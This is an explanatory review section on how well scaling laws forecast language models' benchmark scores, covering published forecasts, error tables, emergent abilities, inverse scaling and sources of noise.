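The best-known direct forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted to know in advance how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs in the HumanEval test, and it extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = a/C^k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and a and k are positive constants. This is the same power law, but OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging. The result corresponds to a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary score whenever problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50% and its geometric mean 30%.

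OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the third-easiest group, where its forecast for GPT-4 was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were almost as good for four of the other groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, so it couldn't adjust the method to fit the results. But the report doesn't give the size of the error in points, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The method also required problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, so the forecast left out the problems on which a large model might have surprised people most.

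Meta used the two-stage method for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 series. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and picked the best size at each compute budget. It used these models to fit a curve relating compute to loss on the correct answers in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. It then added the older Llama 2 models to fit a second curve relating loss to score. The forecast for the 405B model was slightly too low.

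The large model used 3,800 times the compute of the biggest small run, making this one of the longest published extrapolations. The score curve was extrapolated less far because its data included Llama 2 70B, which used about a fiftieth of the large model's compute. Meta had trained Llama 2 on different data and with a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the method assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same score under both recipes.

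Meta showed the result for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, on which GPT-4 had already scored 96.3%. Near the maximum score, changes in loss have little effect on the score, so even a mediocre loss forecast leads to a small error in the predicted score.

### Averages over many tasks

Academic researchers have since published tests with open data. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections. They related the average error rate (the share of wrong answers) over 17 tasks to the loss on general web text:

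error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants. The curves were fitted on six small models. Training all six took about a twentieth of the compute needed for the study's largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens.

The table gives the relative error of the forecasts. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean the forecast was off by 24 percentage points.

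| Forecast | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 80% | 26% | 82% |

The average is far more predictable than any single task, partly because ups and downs on different tasks cancel out. But if those ups and downs were independent, averaging 17 of them would shrink the error only about fourfold, so the 0.05% error must be partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of their six small models, the same forecast missed by 10.64%. Leaving it out reduced the compute of the largest run in the fit from about 1/24 of the target's to about 1/280.

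Loss was much easier to forecast than benchmark scores. The predicted loss was within 0.7% of the true value for the same model and for one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The predictions used 300 times less compute than training the 1.4-billion-parameter model. A developer who wants to forecast scores needs larger trial runs than one who only wants to forecast loss.

### A ladder of small models

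In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined whether one can predict scores on individual tasks more accurately. They tried to predict the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

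The "ladder" consisted of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix. Bhagia and colleagues trained four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 models used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The largest used about 1/80 as much compute as the 7B target and 1/200 as much as the 13B target.

They used the two-stage method with a task loss. The loss curve has the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens. The score curve is a flexible S-curve:

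score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

To fit its four constants, they used about 1,400 snapshots saved while the small models were training. They also added one artificial point, a perfect score at zero loss, to stop the curve from going astray when the small models had barely begun to do well. The forecasts were:

| Test | Predicted, 7B | Actual, 7B | Error, 7B | Error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
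| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2% | 82.0% | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7% | 59.9% | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | −10.4 | −11.1 |

The predictions were off by about 4 points on average, but they were within about 2 points on half of the tests and off by 8 to 11 on two. HellaSwag, the worst-predicted task in Gadre and colleagues' table, was among the best predicted here. A likely reason is that this study used more small models, all with at least 190 million parameters, while the earlier study used six, the smallest with 11 million.

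The MMLU figures are lower than those developers usually advertise because of the scoring method. Normally a model is given all the options and outputs a letter. Here, the option whose text gives the model the lowest loss per byte counts as its answer. Bhagia and colleagues chose this format because models can't reliably pick letters until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models would have shown no trend.

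On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two stages added up. Even with the 7B model's true loss, the score curve would have given a forecast 4.7 points too low. The predicted loss was also 7% too high, which lowered the forecast by another 5.7 points. On Social IQa, the two errors partly cancelled. With the true loss, the score curve would have given a forecast almost 3 points too high, but an overestimated loss pulled it down to 1.2 points below the true score.

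To judge beforehand which forecasts to trust, Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much the loss fluctuates over the last ten snapshots of the largest ladder model. Over ten tasks, the correlation between this fluctuation and the error of the score curve was 0.82 for the 7B target. But that correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, which has both the most fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The idea is sensible, but a weak correlation over nine tasks isn't much support for it.

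The size of the ladder has a clearer effect. The MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the score when it used the full ladder, which took 3.2% of the 7B model's compute to train, and by about 12% when it used only the smallest models, which took 0.1%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues published the most thorough test of the direct method in December 2025. They trained 130 models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The largest had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens. The main test used a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted A and α for each benchmark on runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They then predicted the scores of larger models trained with up to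 6.7 times as much compute.

| Benchmark | Mean absolute error (points) | Relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP (harder programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% |
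| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% |

An average error of 2.0 points is small enough for many decisions. It is also well below the errors Ruan and colleagues found across model families, though the tasks and distances differ.

The gap between SciQ and GSM8K says less about predictability than it seems to. On the fitted curves, SciQ rises by only about 3 points between 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the largest run, because the models already score above 90%. GSM8K rises by about 23 points. Measured against how much the score moved, the two forecasts were about equally good. (The printed table of constants appears to list e^(−α) and ln A under the headings A and α. Read that way, it agrees closely with a separate fit in the same paper, and α runs from 0.13 for WebQS to 0.37 for GSM8K.)

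The held-out set is also small. The paper lists ten runs above the cutoff at this ratio, three of which have the same size and token count. The errors are averages over those ten runs, most of which require less extrapolation than the headline factor of 6.7.

The law assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. That can't be true of a benchmark with wrong answer keys, so Krajewski and colleagues tried a version with a ceiling:

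−ln Q = A/C^α + E

The highest possible score is then e^(−E). For HellaSwag, the fitted maximum was 91% after correction for guessing, and the error fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points. The average error across the twelve benchmarks fell from 2.0 to 1.5 points, although part of that drop may come from a different fitting procedure. For WebQS, the fitted maximum was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be right. The maximum can't be determined from scores that are all far below it.

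More flexible curves didn't clearly help. A broken power law with six constants, which lets the trend bend, had an average error of 2.5 points. It beat the simple law on six of the twelve benchmarks but did much worse on some of the others, including ARC-Easy and GSM8K. Averaging the benchmarks helped somewhat, as it had for Gadre and colleagues. A single curve for the mean of ten corrected scores missed by 1.2 points.

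### Is the detour through loss worth it?

Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct method missed their own models' scores by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 points for a two-stage forecast with a straight score line and 4.7 for one with an S-curve. These figures match the errors on just five multiple-choice tests (both ARC tests, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although they describe them as averages over all benchmarks.

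They attribute this to errors compounding over the two stages. They add that the two-stage curves often fit the small models better but still extrapolate worse. Their averages don't support the claim of a better fit, since the simple law has an R² of 0.986 on the small models and the two-stage versions have 0.943 and 0.974. Some of the extrapolation error may therefore come from the curve shapes they chose for the two stages rather than from using two stages.

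Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they merged their two curves into one formula that predicts the score directly from parameters and tokens, the average relative error rose from 5.9% to 6.8% for the 7B model and from 6.1% to 7.1% for the 13B model. The merged formula failed to fit CommonsenseQA.

The two findings are compatible because the fits were so different. The merged formula had seven constants and only 16 data points, since it could not use snapshots from the middle of training. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law with two constants to dozens of runs at a single ratio. The direct law is simpler and probably better when many finished models are available, at least for short extrapolations. A two-stage method can also use snapshots, which helps when there are only a few small models and the extrapolation is long.

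The choice of loss also affects prediction error. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on general web text, the average relative error for the 7B model fell from 5.9% to 3.0%, and the error on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. They kept the task loss because it did better on MMLU, the test they cared about most. But they compared the losses on the same two target models they used to measure the method's accuracy, so the small MMLU error is somewhat optimistic.

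Researchers have not agreed on which intermediate quantity is best for predicting benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several recent papers that document failures in predicting these scores from scaling laws, and it tests other proxies. One test uses ARC-Challenge scores from the training of OLMo 3 7B.

### The same compute, divided differently

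All of this works best when tokens per parameter stay constant. Gadre and colleagues derived what happens when they don't. Call the ratio M, so that D = M × N. Since C = 6ND, it follows that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Putting these into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, and assuming that its two exponents are equal, gives

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of the original exponent α, and a and b are constants. The ratio appears only in the bracket. A different ratio therefore shifts the whole curve up or down but leaves its steepness alone, and on a logarithmic plot of avoidable loss against compute, models with different ratios lie on parallel lines. Gadre and colleagues saw such lines for ratios from 20 to 640. At a ratio of 5, the results no longer followed the trend.

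The formula also gives the extra compute needed to train at a high ratio of tokens to parameters. With an η of about 0.18, which follows from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, and an ideal ratio of 20, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one trained at the ideal ratio. At 640 tokens per parameter, it needs a little under three times as much. Small departures from the ideal ratio require almost no extra compute. Meta observed the same in its Llama 3 trial runs, where loss barely changed near the best model size and changed even less at larger compute budgets.

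Commercial model families rarely keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the 405B model was trained on 39. The small model improved less per FLOP, so scores rise more steeply with compute across the family than they would if only compute changed. This may explain part of the slope of the straight lines within published families in the previous section.

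For scores, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a version of their law with separate terms:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The held-out error of 1.8 points in the first section belongs to this version. Its published constants make it possible to compare two models with the same compute, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. One has 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the other 1.8 billion parameters and 283 billion tokens. These are values from the fitted formula, but both models lie within the range of the actual runs:

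| Benchmark | 20 tokens per parameter | 160 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 26% |
| HumanEval | 26% | 22% |
| HellaSwag | 73% | 69% |
| PIQA | 78% | 77% |

How the compute is divided hardly affects the PIQA score, but it changes the GSM8K score by 10 points. In the formula, the term for model size accounts for nearly all of the small model's remaining shortfall on GSM8K. Two models with identical compute, data and training code can therefore get clearly different scores, by an amount that depends on the benchmark.

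Separate terms for parameters and data don't always improve a forecast. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss curve based on compute alone. For the 7B model, the compute-only curve was worse on four tests, equal on one and better on three, including both ARC tests. Its average error in loss was slightly lower, at 4.4% against 5.2%. In principle, compute alone can't be sufficient when the ratio of data to parameters varies, as it did in the ladder, but fewer constants are easier to estimate from 16 models.

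*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for GSM8K, measuring the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. It finds that a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fits the existing models more closely than one using compute, whatever the number of attempts. This compares fit only within the range of the data, where a formula with more constants tends to fit better.

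### How far the tests reach

Krajewski and colleagues' largest run used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Their accuracy over a factor of 6.7 doesn't show that the law would hold over a factor of 1,000. The example at the start of this section can illustrate why. Take the same two scores, 50% at 10²¹ FLOP and 60% at 10²², and extend them with three different curves:

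| Compute | −ln Q = A/C^α | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 82% | 84% | 90% |

At 6.7 times the compute, the three forecasts differ by about a point, which is less than the typical error in the study. A test over that increase can't distinguish a good law from a crude one in the middle of the range. At 1,000 times the compute, the straight line is 8 points above the power law, and one step later it reaches 100%. Only long extrapolations could show which curve is right, and the two longest published ones, from OpenAI and Meta, cover a subset of one programming test and a single science quiz. Krajewski and colleagues also note that they report average errors but no prediction intervals, which a company would need to judge the risk of a large error.

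Each of these forecasts was also made for one training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues tested a single dense transformer design with one optimiser, and none of the academic studies includes post-training. When they retrained part of their series on C4, a collection of web text, the same kind of curve fitted well on eight benchmarks after its constants were refitted, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A developer who changes the data therefore needs new small runs to make a new forecast.

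The benchmarks are mostly easy by the standards of leading models. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in its training data. Researchers need easy tests because they can't fit a useful curve unless their small models score above chance. Several also selected tasks on that basis. Gadre and colleagues kept 17 of 46 tasks, and a model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by at least 10 points on each. Bhagia and colleagues dropped Winogrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because scores on the ladder didn't rise steadily with scale. The reported errors of a few points therefore apply to tasks on which small models had already begun to improve.

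## Why do some benchmarks not follow the curve?

The forecasts in the previous section mostly used selected tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzes the results that Gadre and colleagues released for all 46 of their tasks, including the 29 left out of the forecasts, and sorts the tasks by the shape of the curve. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

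### What the 39% measures

The analysis relates scores to loss on validation text, not to compute. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. They give no numerical cut-off for "closely". They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups:

- **Inverse:** the score falls as the loss improves.
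- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction.
- **Noisy:** the score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** the score has no clear direction.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises steeply, so that an S-curve describes it better than a line.

It is debatable whether the last group should count as failures. The first section explained why scores should follow an S-curve, and a task whose scores do so can still count as a failure here. Lourie and colleagues include such tasks because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

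The 39% also reflects how well curves fit, not how well they forecast, because the study didn't fit curves to small models and check them on larger ones. Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, for example, cites the study as evidence that most such curves fail to extrapolate reliably.

The shape of a curve can also depend on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on different datasets. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two projects used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' software offered fewer answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide only because those models covered too narrow a range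 of loss.

The choice of validation text, on which loss is measured, can change how training datasets compare. When loss was measured on the web text C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text reversed which training dataset looked better.

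### Scores with no room to move

Scores near zero give almost no information about how fast larger models will improve. Suppose two models trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP have true scores of 0.5% and 1% on a test where guessing earns nothing. A logistic curve through these points predicts a score of 4% at 10²³ FLOP. On a test of 1,000 questions, an error of 0.3 percentage points in either score is common. If the measured scores are 0.2% and 1.3% instead, the prediction rises to 36%.

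*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from AIME, a mathematics competition. A curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%.

Their remedy is to make the benchmark easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked, or they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. One S-curve covers both variables, with the position on the curve given by

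β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the hint level and the βs are fitted constants. (Three more constants set the floor and the two ends of the curve. For families without known compute, the number of parameters takes its place.) Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The clearest test used Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe on 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model below 10²² FLOP scored 2% or less. The hinted curve, fitted only to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP (a thousandth of the largest model's compute), predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored above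 zero, so it tests the method where ordinary curves are weakest. The method requires a worked solution or a stronger model for every problem.

Scores also change little near the ceiling. Raising a score from 97% to 98% takes 3.4 times the compute at the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated. On a 1,000-question benchmark, chance can shift the gap between two models at those scores by about 0.7 points, so the one-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

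### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The best-known exceptions to smooth scaling are "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that small models lack and large models have, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did clearly better.

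Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance with no such change. The next smaller PaLM model used about an eighth of that compute, so the results don't show how gradual the rise was between the two.

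Requiring every token of an answer to be right, as in the first section's derivation, can turn gradual progress into an apparent jump. With ten tokens and independent errors, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

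Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% is real progress, but it barely changes the score. On a small test, the improvement may not show at all. With 100 questions, a model with 60% per-token accuracy would score zero more than half the time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strongest version of this argument. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence might be a "mirage", because abilities that jump under all-or-nothing metrics improve smoothly under measures such as the probability of each token.

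Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they called all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. They also couldn't use the smoother loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise, which a forecaster needs to know whether or not the jump is an illusion.

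Sharp jumps may also be rarer than the famous examples suggest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a reanalysis of Open LLM Leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is good evidence about averages over many models, but pooling thousands of models could hide jumps that happen at different points in different model families.

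### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps in performance that remain under a better metric. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that learned a method that works on longer numbers and one that didn't.

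The share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size. With only one run per size, the curve jumps if the run at one size fails and the run at the next size succeeds, while a different set of random seeds can give a nearly straight line.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The models still formed two groups.

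They found the same split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs stayed near 0% because the model never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more. The split also appeared in the loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored around chance or above.

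A partly reset model differs from one trained from scratch, and much of this split concerns the answer format rather than knowledge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds evidence from ordinary pretraining. In Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, it found that abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task requires. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a large model with hundreds of seeds.

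So the metric explains some jumps and chance in training explains others. When chance is the cause, a forecast needs to include the probability that a run succeeds as well as the score of a successful run.

### The wrong answers matter too

Multiple-choice tests add a difficulty that has nothing to do with long answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score step by step, for five model families and twelve benchmarks:

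1. The model gives the text of the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is either right or wrong.

On ARC-Challenge, the rank correlation between a question's result and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step, 40% at the second, and even fewer at the third.

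The third drop is partly arithmetic. If a model family gets a question wrong up to some size and right at every larger size, the rank correlation is above 0.75 only when the switch falls in the middle half of the models. The second drop, which occurs when the wrong options enter the calculation, is more informative because the quantity is still continuous. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, but gets it wrong if it puts the other 60% on one of them.

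A smoother metric doesn't solve this. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the options' probabilities, was no better correlated with compute than the correct answer's share of the probability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with compute, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

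They also argue that averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations. That seems too pessimistic for models built with one recipe. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts for ARC-Challenge missed by only 0.7 points on average, so the wrong options must have behaved fairly regularly there. The argument is more convincing for comparisons between recipes, since different training data can lead models to favor different wrong answers.

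### Scores that fall with scale

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores fall and then recover as models grow, which gives a U-shaped curve. A curve that can only rise won't fit either pattern, and a forecast based only on the falling part of a U will wrongly predict that scores keep falling.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark can fall even as loss on the correct answers improves, because a larger model may also assign more probability to a wrong option. Suppose a small model assigns 10% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of three wrong options, so it gets the question right. A larger model assigns 20% to the correct answer, but it has also learned a common misconception and assigns 30% to the option that matches it. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6, but it now gets the question wrong. If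 a still larger model learns to reject the misconception, the score recovers.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. TruthfulQA uses questions selected because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong, and according to Wei and colleagues, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Among DeepMind's Gopher models, only the largest, trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, beat chance, scoring more than 20 points above it.

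A third reason is chance in training. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that over some ranges of model size, the average score fell as models got larger, even though successful runs kept improving. This can happen when a smaller share of runs succeeds. For example, if the share drops from 60% to 40% while the average score of successful runs rises from 80% to 90%, and failed runs score zero, the overall average falls from 48% to 36%.

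### Noise in the test and in the training

The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 50% the standard error is about 3.6 points. A model gains about that much from doubling its compute, at Epoch's average rate of 12 points per tenfold increase. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores would be 5 points if their errors were independent, but it is usually smaller because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

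Adding questions to a benchmark can't remove the noise that comes from training. Van Adrichem and colleagues normally averaged over several Delphi models per compute budget, each trained from a different seed. When they used only the original model at each budget, the average error of their best method on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Many of the studies in the previous section trained one model per setting, so some of the apparent irregularities may come from unlucky training runs.

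Poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, have a similar effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. These results concern loss, but two-stage forecasts use predicted loss to predict benchmark scores.

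### Predicting without a fixed curve

If tasks follow many different curves, one option is to let a neural network learn the shapes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu uses data from the first 20% of a new run to predict the scores in the rest. Its inputs are the scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probability that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text.

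NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that relate score to average loss. The test runs included other seeds, other training data and much larger models. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

The logistic curves received the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but unlike NeuNeu they didn't use the new run's early scores. Those scores turned out to matter most. A version of NeuNeu without any loss information still achieved about 90% of the improvement, so the token-level losses added little. But early scores aren't enough on their own, because an existing general-purpose network for extending learning curves also received them and did only about as well as the logistic fits.

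*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* replaces the general loss with a measure closer to the task. The model reads expert solutions, and the proxy records, for example, how often the expert's next token is among its top five guesses. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 possible proxies. The researchers picked one for each benchmark using early snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, up to step 80,000, and forecast the score at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times the compute. These are six of the ten results and the overall average, in points:

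| Benchmark | Error using proxy | Error using loss | Error using compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. The paper calls it comparable to the best method on the others, but that isn't true of ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA. Each error comes from one forecast for one training run, so the errors near zero are partly luck, and some of the large ones may be too.

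In a separate test, the researchers ranked 18 reasoning models on benchmarks not used in the fitting. A combination of proxies had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. This is a strong result for choosing between existing models, but the researchers had to fit the combination's weights to real scores on other benchmarks.

Both forecasting methods start from a training run that is already under way. A developer can use them to decide whether to continue that run, but not to predict, before training starts, how a model with a hundred times the compute would score. The hinted curves are more relevant to that prediction.

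### Why the studies disagree

Krajewski and colleagues forecast twelve benchmarks to within 2 points on average, while Lourie and colleagues found most tasks irregular. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small model beat chance. That left 17 of the 46 tasks, close to the 18 that Lourie and colleagues called predictable, although the two lists may differ.

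The models were also small. Gadre and colleagues' largest run used about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues list first appeared with more compute than that. Some of the tasks that showed no trend may have been too hard for every model in the study.

The criteria also differ. Krajewski and colleagues measured how many points a forecast missed by, and allowed the score to follow a curve. A breakthrough task can pass that test but fail one that requires a straight line. The reverse can also happen, since a task stuck at chance is easy to forecast until its score starts to rise.

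Differences in training recipe explain less of the irregularity. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, while scaling on downstream tasks in general is much noisier. But Lourie and colleagues found that most tasks were irregular even when training data and validation text were held constant.

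These differences also don't explain why CommonsenseQA follows a clean curve in one project and changes direction in another. Lourie and colleagues list several differences between the two set-ups but didn't test which one was responsible. BoolQ is also hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues left it out of their forecasts, and it had the largest error among the ten standard benchmarks that Hu and colleagues report separately. NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average score from the training runs.

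No study has yet produced a well-tested rule for predicting which benchmarks will have scores that follow a curve. Developers have to train a series of small models for each new set-up, preferably with several seeds, and check whether scores on the benchmark they care about follow one.

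## Does the relationship hold across different architectures?

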